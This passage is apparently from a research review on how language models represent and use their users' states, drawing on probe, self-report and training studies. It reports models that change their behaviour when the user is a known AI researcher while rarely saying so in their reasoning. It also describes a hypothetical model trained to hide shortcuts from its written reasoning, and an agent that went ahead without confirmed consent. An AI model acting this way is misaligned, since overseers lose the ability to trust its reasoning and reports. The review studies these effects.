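- *Brief training.* The researchers make three small updates to a few added parameters, using the same worked example, and undo them before the next question.

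The reminder raised Llama's predictions of behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. Brief training alone raised them to 37.1%, and the two together to 69.7%.

The improvement with the reminder is the best evidence for latent competence, because the reminder contains only what the model had just produced. Llama had the right state in almost every story, and its accuracy more than doubled when the reminder placed that state next to the question. GPT-4o improved in the same way in the original SimpleToM tests, from 49.5% to 82.8%. But Llama still got 36.8% of its predictions wrong with the reminder, so failure to recall the state does not explain all of its errors.

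The worked example raised Llama's correct predictions to 66.0% but lowered its correct judgements from 26.2% to 14.0%. The example seems to have taught Llama something narrower than taking account of what the character knows, which should have improved both answers. Mary pays for the crisps because she doesn't know about the mould, and paying was reasonable for the same reason.

### Why recovery does not prove prior knowledge

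Help can give a model a new ability as well as reveal one it already had. Each SimpleToM question has two options, and the correct one is always what an unaware person would do. A model could learn from a single example to choose the option in which nothing unusual happens. Llama's original accuracy was so far below 50% that reversing every prediction would have scored 71.1%, more than any of the help achieved. Some of the recovery may therefore have come from correcting a bias towards one type of answer. Saxena and colleagues also tried examples from other types of story, but note that this doesn't rule out such a bias.

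Saxena and colleagues' training experiments suggest that the gains came from the answers. When they trained Llama on the same stories without the answers, its overall SimpleToM score barely changed, from 51.5% to 51.7%, compared with 54.2% when the answers were included. The difference was larger on Hi-ToM, a test of nested beliefs such as where Anne thinks Sally thinks the marble is. Training on the stories alone left the score at 41.4%, while training with the answers raised it to 54.4%. The answered questions in Hi-ToM are about the same story as the test question, so they may reveal facts that help answer it. The researchers conclude that ordinary testing understates what the models can achieve, but they do not conclude that the models already had all the knowledge they needed.

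A model's failure to improve when given the correct state is also inconclusive. In DynToM, a character's mental states change over five scenes, and the model has to choose the correct description of the changes from seven or eight options. The researchers supplied the oracle state, a table of the correct beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions in each scene. This raised Llama's score only from 19.7% to 22.0%, but worked examples without the table raised it to 32.6%, so the small gain from the table doesn't show that Llama can't reason about such changes when it has the states. GPT-oss-20B stayed between 13.0% and 14.5% whatever help it got, about the level of guessing. It may lack the ability, or the researchers may not have found the right help. All three models they tested were small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently.

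### What a probe can and cannot establish

A probe looks for the state directly. In the job example, the usual kind turns the activations at one layer and one position, *h*₁ to *h*_d, into a probability in two steps:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + … + *w*_d*h*_d + *b*

P(wanted the job) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the probabilities match the correct labels of the training conversations as closely as possible, with a penalty on large weights so that the probe doesn't fit chance patterns in the sample. Training doesn't change the language model.

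Activations carry traces of everything in the text, so a probe can succeed by detecting a trivial feature. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes probes that predict from a prompt whether a model will write working code, but prompt length alone predicts this better than guessing. Similarly, if the users who dreaded an offer had written longer messages, a probe might detect length and appear to detect dread. Experimenters therefore compare a probe with simple features of the text, train a second probe on random numbers to see how much the classifier can achieve by itself, and test on types of conversation not used in training.

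Even when a probe passes these checks, the model may not use the information, because its later layers may read the activations along other directions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests this with a probe for whether a statement is true. The researchers split the probe into smaller features and switched some of them off to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Switching off features chosen for both their activity and their match to the probe's direction changed the behaviour nearly three times as often as switching off features chosen for their match alone.

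A model can also encode information before it can express it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) follows Pythia-6.9B through its training. A probe could tell whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural before the model's choice of verb reflected it. The probe learns its own direction from the labels, while the model can only use the difference between its output weights for the two verb forms. Until the two directions line up, the model can choose the wrong verb form even when its activations encode whether the subject is singular or plural.

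### A model that always answers yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, traced where such information is lost. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half had one change that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

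A probe on the model's activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an *AUC* of 0.964. This means it would score a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one 96.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 1,200 problems shared 30 logical structures, and every test used a structure the probe had not trained on.

They then looked at the output scores from which the model computes its probabilities for the next word. Here the answer depends on the *margin*:

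margin = score for "yes" − score for "no"

The model answers "yes" whenever the margin is above zero. Suppose valid conclusions get margins of about 6 and invalid ones about 3. The model will answer "yes" to all of them, though a cut-off of 4.5 would separate the two groups. Something close to this happened in Qwen3-0.6B. Its margins had an AUC of 0.887, but all were positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. When the researchers moved the cut-off to a value fitted on other logical structures, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%.

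Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, raising accuracy to 81.4%. The examples moved the average margin to almost exactly zero but largely preserved the order of the cases. Worked examples may have helped Llama on SimpleToM in a similar way, but SimpleToM's stories can't show whether they did, because the character never knows the crucial fact.

Comparing the probe with the margin distinguishes three faults that look identical in the answers:

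| Fault | Probe | Margin | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cut-off is in the wrong place | High AUC | High AUC | Move the cut-off |
| The output doesn't read the information | High AUC | AUC near 0.5 | Use or change the activations |
| No information is detectable | AUC near 0.5 | AUC near 0.5 | None of these |

The main fault in Qwen3-0.6B was the cut-off. The probe did better than the margin by 0.076, so a little information was also lost before the output, but this difference shrank to about 0.01 in the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The largest version was right 84.8% of the time, compared with 93.2% for the 4-billion version, because 113 of its replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". Applying a fitted cut-off to its margins raised its accuracy to 94.2%. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a related gap, in which models encode the direction of cause and effect but fail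 to express it in yes/no answers.

Villuri and colleagues also checked that their method could return a null result. They described an ant moving around a grid and asked whether the ant ended at a given position. After four to six moves, the probe's AUC was 0.58 and the margin's was 0.54, both close to the chance level of 0.5, so the method found almost no information about the ant's position. After two or three moves, the figures were 0.70 and 0.59.

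The logic result has a weakness, because an altered conclusion often sounds implausible on its own. When the researchers deleted the premises, a probe's AUC fell only from 0.962 to 0.817. The clearest evidence that the model had compared the conclusion with the premises comes from invalid conclusions that swapped the roles of two things. For these, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. Probes looked much less useful when the models wrote their own conclusions, because ten features of the visible text, such as its length, predicted whether a conclusion was correct at least as well.

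Someone testing a chat assistant may therefore learn more from output probabilities than from the single reply a user sees. When sampled at a higher temperature, Qwen models wrote follow-up messages that they almost never wrote under greedy decoding. In the job example, a model might console both women but assign condolences a much lower probability for the one who dreaded an offer.

### A correct probe on a wrong answer

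A probe that is right when the model is wrong seems to show that the model lost the information on the way to its output. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a counterexample. Let the right answer *Z* be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and suppose that the final activations contain *Z*. The model gives these scores:

score for answer 0 = 0

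score for answer 1 = *Z* − 2

The score for answer 1 is either −2 or −1, always below 0, so the model answers 0 every time and is wrong whenever *Z* is 1. A probe on the activations gets *Z* right in all of those cases, but so would anyone who looked at the scores, since −1 always means that *Z* is 1. The information about *Z* is lost only when the model picks the answer with the highest score.

The researchers tested whether Pythia-1.4B loses information between its final activations and its output. The model read six pairs, each linking a name to a task, then some distracting text, and had to give the task for one of the names. The researchers trained one decoder on the final activations and another on the model's scores for the candidate tasks. On the 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong, they did not detect any advantage for the decoder trained on activations. This is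 weak evidence that no information was lost, because the decoders were right on only 14.0% and 18.1% of these questions, about what you would get by guessing among the six tasks in the text.

The pair also tried to correct errors by shifting the activations at one layer away from the model's answer and towards the answer a probe had read from that layer. In the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, this corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a shift of the same size in a random direction corrected 21. On a full set of 400 questions, accuracy rose from 32.3% to 75.3%. The direction can clearly affect the answer, but the model may not use it without this intervention.

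In an earlier version of the same model, the researchers repaired 239 of 298 errors when they pushed the model towards the correct answer, but only 56 when they pushed it towards the probe's answer. The later layers could use a correct answer that the researchers supplied, even though the probe was mostly unable to find one. Repairing errors with the oracle state is therefore poor evidence that the model already had that state.

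### What a model assumes about its user

A model can also have a definite but mistaken picture of a user. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, therefore compare their readouts with what they call a *revealed belief*. They continue a conversation with a question whose answer depends on the user, such as where to renew a driving licence. If the model recommends an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan. A good readout should agree with such assumptions, and changing the state it reads should change the model's behaviour to match.

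Researchers trained a second language model to answer questions about the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. On real conversations, the second model identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked Llama directly. It matched Llama's revealed belief 73% of the time, so it was picking up Llama's assumption more than the user's actual gender.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, built a tool that both reads and rewrites such assumptions. It covers 13 attributes, including education, income, emotional state and trust in AI, and works in four steps:

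1. After each of about 58,000 conversations, the researchers ask a model multiple-choice questions about the user and record the probability of each answer.
2. They compress the model's activations *h* at the end of the conversation into a list of 128 numbers, **v** = **A***h*.
3. They give a second copy of the model the question without the conversation, and add the compressed information to its activations, *h*′ = *h* + **B****v**.
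4. They adjust **A** and **B** until the second copy gives the same answers as the first.

The second copy has no access to the conversation, so anything it gets right about this particular user must come from the 128 numbers. Probes on these numbers did nearly as well as probes on the full activations, which are 32 times as long.

To change an assumption, the researchers shifted the numbers from one value towards another, for example from male to female. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed 78% of the answers about the chosen attribute, compared with 21% for a similar change to the full activations and 13% for a random one. The edits also changed 37% of answers about other attributes. The advantage was smaller in Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The researchers also found that a model's assumptions about its user's intentions influence whether it refuses a request.

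Most of this evidence concerns state reports. The tool is trained on a model's answers to direct questions, and the main test of rewriting counts changes in the same kind of answer. Holmov and colleagues also give examples of changes in ordinary output, such as a different film recommendation, but don't report how often they occur. They haven't yet followed how the state changes over a long conversation, so their tool shows that a model has a representation of its user but doesn't show whether the model keeps it up to date.

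Their results also show that probes trained on artificial conversations can do poorly on natural ones. Probes trained on messages that announced a trait scored 0.99 on similar messages but 0.43 on natural conversations with Llama. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both. A probe trained on users who write "I did not want this job" might miss the same feeling in a woman who only hints at it.

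### States that are unused, unreported or false

The user's state may be present in a model's activations and still have little effect on what the model says about the user or how it replies. According to *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, Llama-3.2-3B encodes a user's age group but is poor at stating it or acting on it. Pushing the activations towards the correct age group improved both, and pushing them away from it worsened both.

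A model can also act on information about a user without mentioning it. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told 24 models who they were talking to, then asked each how confident it was that it would stick to its decision in an ethical dilemma. When the user was a well-known Anthropic researcher, 22 of the models reported lower confidence than with ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 changed their behaviour significantly but mentioned the user's identity in less than 2% of their written reasoning. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) reports a similar result for hidden hints, where a readout of a model's activations revealed that it had used a hint, even when asking the model did not reveal this.

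Sometimes the state is present and used, but false. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in Russian or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with two more copies of the model, one that described activations in words and one that tried to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. In a conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions referred to a user whose first language was Russian long before the reply began, and before any plausible clue in the message.

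This led the researchers to a fault in the training data, which paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. A tester who saw only the Russian reply might have concluded that the model couldn't tell which language to use. The descriptions also contain invented details about the text, so the researchers treated them as hypotheses and looked for independent confirmation. They accept that nobody can observe a model's true beliefs directly.

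### How a question changes the state it asks about

The simplest way to find out about a model's internal state is to ask the model to rate it. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such ratings with probes in eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. They studied the model's own happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness, each defined by the model's activations. Happiness, for example, meant how closely the activations resembled those behind happy writing rather than sad writing. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each model. At each turn they asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9, then removed the question and answer before continuing.

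The researchers read the probes over the reply before the rating question and again at the start of the answer to it. Where ratings and probes were clearly related, the earlier reading explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings and the later one 13.6%. Probe scores at the start of an answer to the rating question differed from those at the start of an ordinary next reply by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Readings at the start of consecutive ordinary replies correlated at 0.50, but the correlation fell to 0.12 when one of the replies answered a rating question.

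A question about the length of the previous reply shifted the probe readings as much as the question about feelings did, so the shift may come less from thinking about feelings than from switching to a new task where the model is about to write a single digit. Martorell and Bianchi add that the later reading may partly reflect the rating itself. A new question doesn't change the activations for earlier text, so the earlier state remains available to the model, but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that the ratings depended on it.

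The ratings did depend on the activations. Pushing the activations towards one end of a scale moved the average rating 0.9 to 2.1 points in the expected direction. But a rating was more closely related to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of 32 cases, and larger models did no better. The model's ratings of its own state also resembled its ratings of the user's state.

Research on other kinds of self-report has produced mixed results. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes adding a pattern associated with pain to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The pattern could still be decoded where the model formed its report, but the model did not report pain. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which includes tests of the larger Claude Opus 4.1, finds that models have some ability to recognise the concepts in their own activations.

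Questions about users can distort the result too. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman, whatever the conversation contained. They found two questions about gender that worked well for Llama-3.1-8B, but none that avoided a strong bias for the 70-billion-parameter version.

### What internal evidence adds to behaviour

A supporter of the behavioural view can accept nearly all of this. Choi and colleagues use behaviour to decide whether a readout is right, and Qwen3-0.6B's ability to judge conclusions was evident in its output scores and in its answers after four examples. If understanding is a disposition to respond correctly, those answers are part of the disposition. But it is hard to decide how much help to allow. Reminding the model of its own answer gives it almost no new information, while training it on answered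 questions can create the disposition that the training was meant to reveal. If there were no limit on help, any system that can learn a task would count as already able to do it.

Internal evidence can show that a model used a shortcut to reach correct answers, or that it had a good internal account of the state even when its answers were very poor. Probes trained on announced traits did not transfer to natural conversations, which is what we would expect if the model represented the same fact in several disconnected ways. However, the announcements all followed one template, so the probes may just have learned its wording.

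The evidence most strengthens the view that understanding consists of separate abilities. Llama-3.1-8B could report a character's ignorance but often failed to use it, and the models in Zhong and colleagues' study used a user's identity but rarely mentioned it in their reasoning. The two findings aren't a double dissociation, because they involve different models and different kinds of state. They do show that a wrong reply or a missing report isn't enough to conclude that the state is absent. A failed probe isn't enough either, since a simple probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

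## Whether training one ability improves the other

Training experiments avoid the problem of comparing models of different sizes, because the experimenter trains a single model to raise one score and measures what else changes. If training for better replies also improves tracking, then better replies are some evidence of better understanding, at least for that kind of training. If tracking stays the same, a developer who judged it by the replies would wrongly conclude that it had improved.

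Most of these experiments use *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task several times, a program or another model gives each attempt a score called the *reward*, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Training optimizes only the reward, so any other improvement is a side effect. To check that a particular reward caused a change, researchers compare the model with a control, a copy trained the same way but without that reward.

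### Rewarding an account of what the user needs

In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small agents to book restaurants, hotels and trains for users simulated by another model. After the user's opening message, each later sentence from the user had a 40% chance of being replaced with the word "inaudible" before it reached the agent. The simulated user wasn't told which sentences were missing, so the agent had to keep track of what the booking required and which details it had not received.

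The researchers tried rewarding this tracking directly. In one run, Qwen3.5-2B wrote an account of the task after each conversation, and training rewarded the account's accuracy separately from the booking. After 15 steps, accuracy had risen from 0.51 to 0.59, but booking success was 2.4 points below the control's, a difference small enough to be noise.

This run could easily have missed a real benefit. The model wrote its account after the conversation ended, so it couldn't consult the account while booking, and any benefit had to come through parameters that the two tasks share. The benefit would also have been small. If each extra point of tracking added 0.3 points to booking success, as in the earlier invented example, an 8-point rise in tracking would add only 2.4 points, too little for this run to detect.

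In another experiment, the agent wrote its account at every turn, and the account's accuracy was added to the reward. After 60 steps, the agent succeeded in 59.1% of validation tasks, compared with 65.5% for the control. It had learned to fill in the form, but it recorded the known details correctly in only 66% to 69% of turns. Among attempts at the same task, the score for the account had almost no correlation with success (−0.07 to 0.04), so adding it to the reward added noise. In 13% to 17% of attempts, the added score caused training to discourage an attempt it would otherwise have encouraged, or the reverse.

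Training for booking success didn't improve state reports either. When the researchers asked versions of Qwen3.5-4B with and without this training which details the customer had not yet provided, the models listed 62% to 65% of the missing details, but also 53% to 58% of the details they had received. The question was answerable, since the larger gpt-oss-120b listed 75% of the missing details and only 2% of the others. Yet in the main tests, training Qwen3.5-4B on complete replies raised its booking success from 77.3% to 85.5% with complete replies, and from 69.0% to 74.6% with masked ones. This is close to the pattern that would mislead a developer, though some of the labels for missing details were wrong, and an agent's answer to a direct question may not reflect the information it uses when it acts.

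A prompt warning that the customer's reply might be incomplete made the agent ask questions five times as often after a masked reply, but changed success by only +1.9 points in the untrained model and −1.2 in a trained one. To find out what a well-timed question could achieve, the researchers copied 150 conversations at points where masking seemed to have removed something important, then continued each copy in several ways. Restoring the lost text raised the reward by 11.0 points. Asking the customer once to repeat the message recovered 41% of that gain. Asking after every masked reply recovered 12%, and telling the agent which booking details were missing recovered 14%. A later check found labelling errors in 45 of the 150 cases, and in the other 105 a single question recovered 25%.

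In a simulated shop, training even weakened the link between the user's state and the agent's actions. The reward depended only on the final contents of the shop's database, and training with complete replies raised Qwen3.5-4B's success from 46.7% to 53.9%. When masking hid the user's "yes" to a proposed action, the untrained agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time, while the trained agent went ahead 78% of the time. The user had agreed, so going ahead did not lower the score, but the agent could not have known about the agreement.

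### Using the account to compare attempts

The written account became useful when Bao and colleagues stopped rewarding its accuracy and used it to sort the agent's turns. The standard method they started from, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task, in this case eight:

credit for an attempt = (its reward − average reward) / spread of the rewards

If four of the eight attempts succeed, the average and the spread are both 0.5. Every turn in a successful attempt, even a pointless search, then gets a credit of +1, and every turn in a failed attempt gets −1.

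Their own method, STAGPO, adds a comparison between single turns:

1. Before each action, the agent writes down what the task needs, what is still missing and what it has tried.
2. A program reduces this account to a short label, which records the kind of booking, which details the agent has, and how the last search or booking turned out.
3. The program groups turns that have the same label, provided they come from at least three attempts.
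4. Each turn gains or loses credit according to how its attempt ended compared with the others in the group. Success counts for less the more turns it takes to reach, by a factor of 0.95 per turn.

Suppose three attempts reach a point where the agent knows the area, the type of food and the number of people, but not the day. Two ask for the day and succeed four turns later, so each scores 0.95⁴ = 0.81. The third books without asking and fails, so it scores 0. The group average is 0.54, so asking adds an extra (0.81 − 0.54) / 0.5 = 0.54, and booking without the day subtracts a further 0.54 / 0.5 = 1.08. The training can now single out the decision whether to ask for the day before booking.

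These are the results for Qwen3.5-2B with masked replies, averaged over three training runs. All three versions began with brief training on 33 of the model's own successful conversations.

| Agent writes an account | Training compares turns by it | Successful bookings |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 62.5% |
| Yes | No | 60.1% |
| Yes | Yes | 76.8% |

Writing the account improved performance only when training also used it to compare turns. GRPO works better without the preliminary training, reaching 72.0%, so the fairest estimate of STAGPO's improvement over GRPO is 4.8 points. STAGPO needs the preliminary training and scored only 67.1% without it.

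This can work even when the accounts are wrong, because the program can still group comparable turns if the agent makes the same mistake in every attempt. Better bookings are therefore not evidence that the accounts became more accurate.

### Similar belief scores, different conversations

Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, trained an assistant's memory and left the assistant unchanged. One model kept a summary of a simulated user's goals, preferences, constraints and mood, and updated it every turn. The assistant saw only this summary, the previous exchange and the user's latest message. The belief score is a model's rating, from 1 to 10, of the final summary's accuracy. GPT-4.1 rated the user's satisfaction on the same scale. Without any summary, satisfaction averaged 8.58.

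| Memory system | Belief score | Satisfaction compared with no summary | Claims that contradict the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the belief score alone | 8.79 | −0.30 | 7.04% |
| MemAgent, an earlier method | 8.98 | −0.28 | 9.35% |
| MaxIM | 9.00 | +0.05 | 4.27% |

The belief scores are within 0.21 points of each other, but two of the three systems made conversations worse than they were with no summary. Jeong and colleagues think inaccurate summaries led the assistant to make false assumptions. The belief score may not reflect this because it covers only the end of the conversation, and a summary could mislead the assistant for several turns before the model corrects it.

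MaxIM adds a reward for every update to the summary. Part of this reward measures how much the summary helps another model predict the user's true state:

log P(true state | summary) − log P(true state | no summary)

The average covers the words that describe the state. If the summary raises the probability of a word from 0.2 to 0.8, that word contributes log 4, or about 1.39. The rest of the reward measures how much more probable the summary becomes when the other model also sees the previous summary and the latest messages. An invented detail doesn't become more probable, so it adds nothing to this part. When the researchers removed this part, contradictions rose to 6.48% and satisfaction fell to 0.18 below the level without a summary.

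False claims don't fully explain the results, however. A version trained only on the added rewards, without the belief score, had contradictions in 10.53% of its claims. That was more than either of the harmful systems, yet satisfaction was the same as with no summary. Across all seven systems, the rank correlation between fewer contradictions and higher satisfaction, calculated from the published averages, is only 0.07. The contradiction figures cover only the final summaries, so errors earlier in the conversation may have mattered more.

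MaxIM's gain over having no summary was negligible, at 0.05 points out of 10, but satisfaction was about 0.35 points higher with MaxIM than with either of the other two systems in the table. The three systems had almost the same belief scores, so a developer choosing by belief score would have had little reason to prefer any of them.

### Rewarding the belief and the solution together

In *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), every user makes a request based on a mistaken belief. One user sees an error message about a missing software package and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it won't help. A model has to describe the user's belief and relevant background, and propose a solution. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, scores all three.

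The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that combined these scores with a small bonus for following the format:

reward = 0.1 × format + 0.25 × belief + 0.25 × background + 0.4 × solution

The table shows scores out of 100 when the model is given ten turns of conversation, averaged over the four subject areas from the published results.

| Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
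| Belief | 34.5 | 45.4 |
| Background | 18.7 | 23.2 |
| Solution | 31.6 | 41.1 |

All three rose, but training rewarded all three, so the gains don't show that better beliefs produced better solutions. Rewarding only the solutions might have improved them just as much.

The gains carried over to questions about culture, which the training data did not include. On those questions, the belief score rose from 40.9 to 52.4 and the solution score from 24.8 to 33.8. The model could also have improved by learning to doubt every request, which would raise scores in every subject because every user in the test is mistaken. Such a model might do worse with users whose requests are sound, but the test includes no such users.

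An intervention gives better evidence that the state affects the solution. Ruan and colleagues generally raised the solution score by giving models the correct description of a user's belief and background before asking for a solution. When they supplied descriptions from other scenarios instead, every model's average score fell. The improvement therefore depended on the description's content, not merely on having more text about a user.

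### Rewarding only the final answer

Tack and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for fewer than 50 steps on maths problems presented as conversations, in which the user's request changes until it matches a known problem. They rewarded only the final answer. The model's accuracy on such conversations rose from 64.0% to 76.0%, while its accuracy on the original problems hardly changed, from 94.0% to 95.0%. Most of the gain must therefore have come from handling the conversation better rather than from better maths.

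That could mean the model got better at tracking the state or at using it. Suppose the model never answers correctly when it has the user's final request wrong, and otherwise does as well as on the original problems. It would then have had the request right in 64/94 = 68% of conversations before training and 76/95 = 80% afterwards. But a model that always had the request right and learned to use it more often would produce the same scores. To tell these apart, the researchers would have had to ask the model, both before and after training, what the user wanted.

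It is also possible that the model learned something narrower than either. Most of the users' messages came from templates, so it could have learned that a value after "Wait, I need to correct that" replaces an earlier one. That would help it track corrections like these, but it might not help when a user changes their mind less explicitly.

Shekkizhar and colleagues tested whether training a model to collaborate would also make it better at writing the user's next message. They trained Qwen3.5-2B on conversations about 200 hard maths problems, using two methods. Fine-tuning taught the model to imitate the assistant's side of about 5,000 examples. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model based on how the conversation went after a reply. Neither method trained the model to write user messages.

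| Version | Correct maths answers | Grounded follow-ups, instruction tasks | Grounded follow-ups, health conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.9% | 1.0% | 36.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 40.3% | 48.0% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.4% | 10.0% | 46.5% |

Reinforcement learning improved both abilities. Fine-tuning raised the model's follow-up score far more than reinforcement learning did, but lowered its maths accuracy by over a third, probably because the model lost some of its earlier training or fitted the new examples too closely. The fine-tuned version is better at follow-ups than the version trained with reinforcement learning and worse at maths, the kind of reversal Davies requires for a double dissociation. However, neither score measures state tracking directly.

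### A planner built around the user's state

Developers can also build state tracking into an assistant without training it. *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, PUMA, that does this for counselling that helps people change a habit. PUMA prompts a language model to estimate how ready the client is to change and to predict how each possible action would affect the client. For each action, it adds the uncertainty about the client that would remain to the gap between the predicted response and the one the counsellor wants, then picks the action with the lowest total.

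With Qwen3-8B, 75.9% of simulated clients reached the stage of preparing to change, compared with 52.0% for the best rival system. When the researchers removed the estimate of the client's state, the figure fell to 62.1%. It fell to the same level when they removed either the predictions from the planner's input or the rule for choosing actions. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 29 clients, which would mean that four fewer clients reached that stage after each removal.

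More accurate tracking probably explains only part of PUMA's success. On recorded sessions, PUMA identified the client's current stage 68.9% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a single long prompt. Its larger advantage may come from planning how to use the estimate. The simulated clients also move through the same stages that PUMA estimates, and real people may not follow them as neatly. The model that judged the counselling rated PUMA above human counsellors, 4.37 to 3.85, which suggests that its ratings depend on the style of the replies as well as the quality of the counselling.

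### Training a report without the behaviour

Training could also change what a model reports more than what it does. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model can incur fewer penalties by taking fewer shortcuts, or by taking just as many and mentioning them less often. In the second case, someone who read only the reasoning would wrongly conclude that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

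This invented case concerns the model's own conduct, but reports about a user's state face a similar risk. If training rewards a model for writing that a user is satisfied, the model may write this more often whether or not its users are satisfied. Bao and colleagues' agent likewise learned the form of a good account without recording the known details more accurately. Once training has targeted a report, we need other evidence to know whether the state it describes has improved.

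### Why some abilities improve together

One likely reason for the difference is how much the reward depends on the state. A model can't reliably solve Tack and colleagues' problems if it keeps using a value that the user has corrected, but the shopping agent could earn its reward by assuming that the user had agreed. A second test of MaxIM supports this explanation. A model had to answer questions about a scientific paper from a short summary alone, so it couldn't use recent messages. MaxIM scored 66.4%, compared with 54.4% for a summariser trained only on the final answers. In conversation, where the assistant did well without a summary, MaxIM barely helped.

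It probably also matters when the model writes the account and how it uses it. BASIS had the model write down the user's belief before proposing a solution, while in one of Bao and colleagues' experiments the agent wrote the account only after the booking. But writing an account before each action didn't help Bao and colleagues' agent until they changed how training assigned credit, so having the state available is not enough for a model to learn to use it.

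These explanations are tentative because the studies differ in many ways. Apart from MaxIM, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, the trained models had 2 to 8 billion parameters, and several results come from single training runs. Larger models may share more between tracking and replying, or may already track well enough that only better use of the state would raise their scores. Nearly all the users were simulated, and simulated users tend to reveal their state in predictable ways that models can learn to exploit during training.

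The choice of judge may also bias the results. Programs checked the bookings and the maths answers, but language models scored BASIS, the follow-ups and the counselling. In BASIS, the same model scored both beliefs and solutions. If training taught Qwen3-8B to write in a way that this judge scores highly, both scores could rise together even if Qwen3-8B understood its users no better.

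## How to test replies and state tracking separately

If the same judge scores a model's replies and its account of the user, a change in writing style can raise both scores. Several of the tests described so far had other faults, such as characters who never knew the crucial fact, or wrong options that all came from one model. An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by deciding on the right answers in advance, testing conversations in pairs, and scoring each ability separately.

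### Define the state and find out what it is

Before any model replies, the experimenter should write down which facts about the user matter and what kind of reply would be right for each possible state. In the job conversation, the state could be just whether the woman wanted the job. The right reply would be practical help if she didn't and sympathy if she did. An experimenter who decides this after reading the replies can usually find a state that makes the replies look right.

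The experimenter also needs to know the true state, and each way of finding it has a weakness:

| Source | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own labels | A participant marks each message "relieved" or "sad" | People often can't name what they feel, and may label it differently later |
| A scripted state | A simulated user has instructions to dread an offer | The messages may not express the script, and real people may behave differently |
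| A checkable task | A booking must meet the user's requirements | The result can be right by luck, and it leaves out what the user felt |

Qian and colleagues use simulated users partly because people can rarely put their moment-to-moment thoughts into words. Checkable tasks avoid this problem but measure less. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports a study in which 451 people worked through 165 tasks with an AI agent. The automatic pass-or-fail rules missed much of what these people reported about the quality of the help. A sensible compromise is to use scripted states for the main test, then check whether the models rank in the same order with a smaller set of real users.

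### Check that a simulated user expresses its state

Simulated users tend to make an assistant's job too easy. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) lists excessive helpfulness and revealing information too early among simulators' known faults. The study with 451 people also compared 31 simulators and found them too cooperative and too alike in style, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users ask more questions and are more polite than real ones, and they represent speakers of African American Vernacular English especially poorly.

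One useful check is whether a judge who hasn't seen the script can identify the state from the dialogue. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports this check on simulated users seeking emotional support. Each user had one of three levels of openness, two levels of emotional intensity and four levels of trust, giving 24 possible states. A separate language model read five dialogues for each state. It identified the level of openness in 86.7% of dialogues, intensity in 92.5% and trust in 82.5%.

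The judge got all three parts of the recorded state right in 68.3% of the dialogues, compared with the 4% expected from guessing. In the other dialogues, an assistant might lose marks for missing something the user never showed. Wei and colleagues also checked whether the users stayed in character, and 92.5% of the dialogues kept the original person, event and need. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic judge in 90% of the 30 cases they inspected.

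Dropping every dialogue that the judge misreads would make the labels cleaner but would also remove the subtle cases where good tracking matters most. The experimenter should report results with and without these dialogues. People should also do some of the judging, since two language models may share conventions for expressing distrust that a human reader would miss.

Agreement between a simulated user's thoughts and words is weaker evidence. Qian and colleagues defend their satisfaction scores partly by arguing that each user's inner thoughts, explanation and message are consistent. But the same model wrote all three, so they could be consistent without resembling a real person's.

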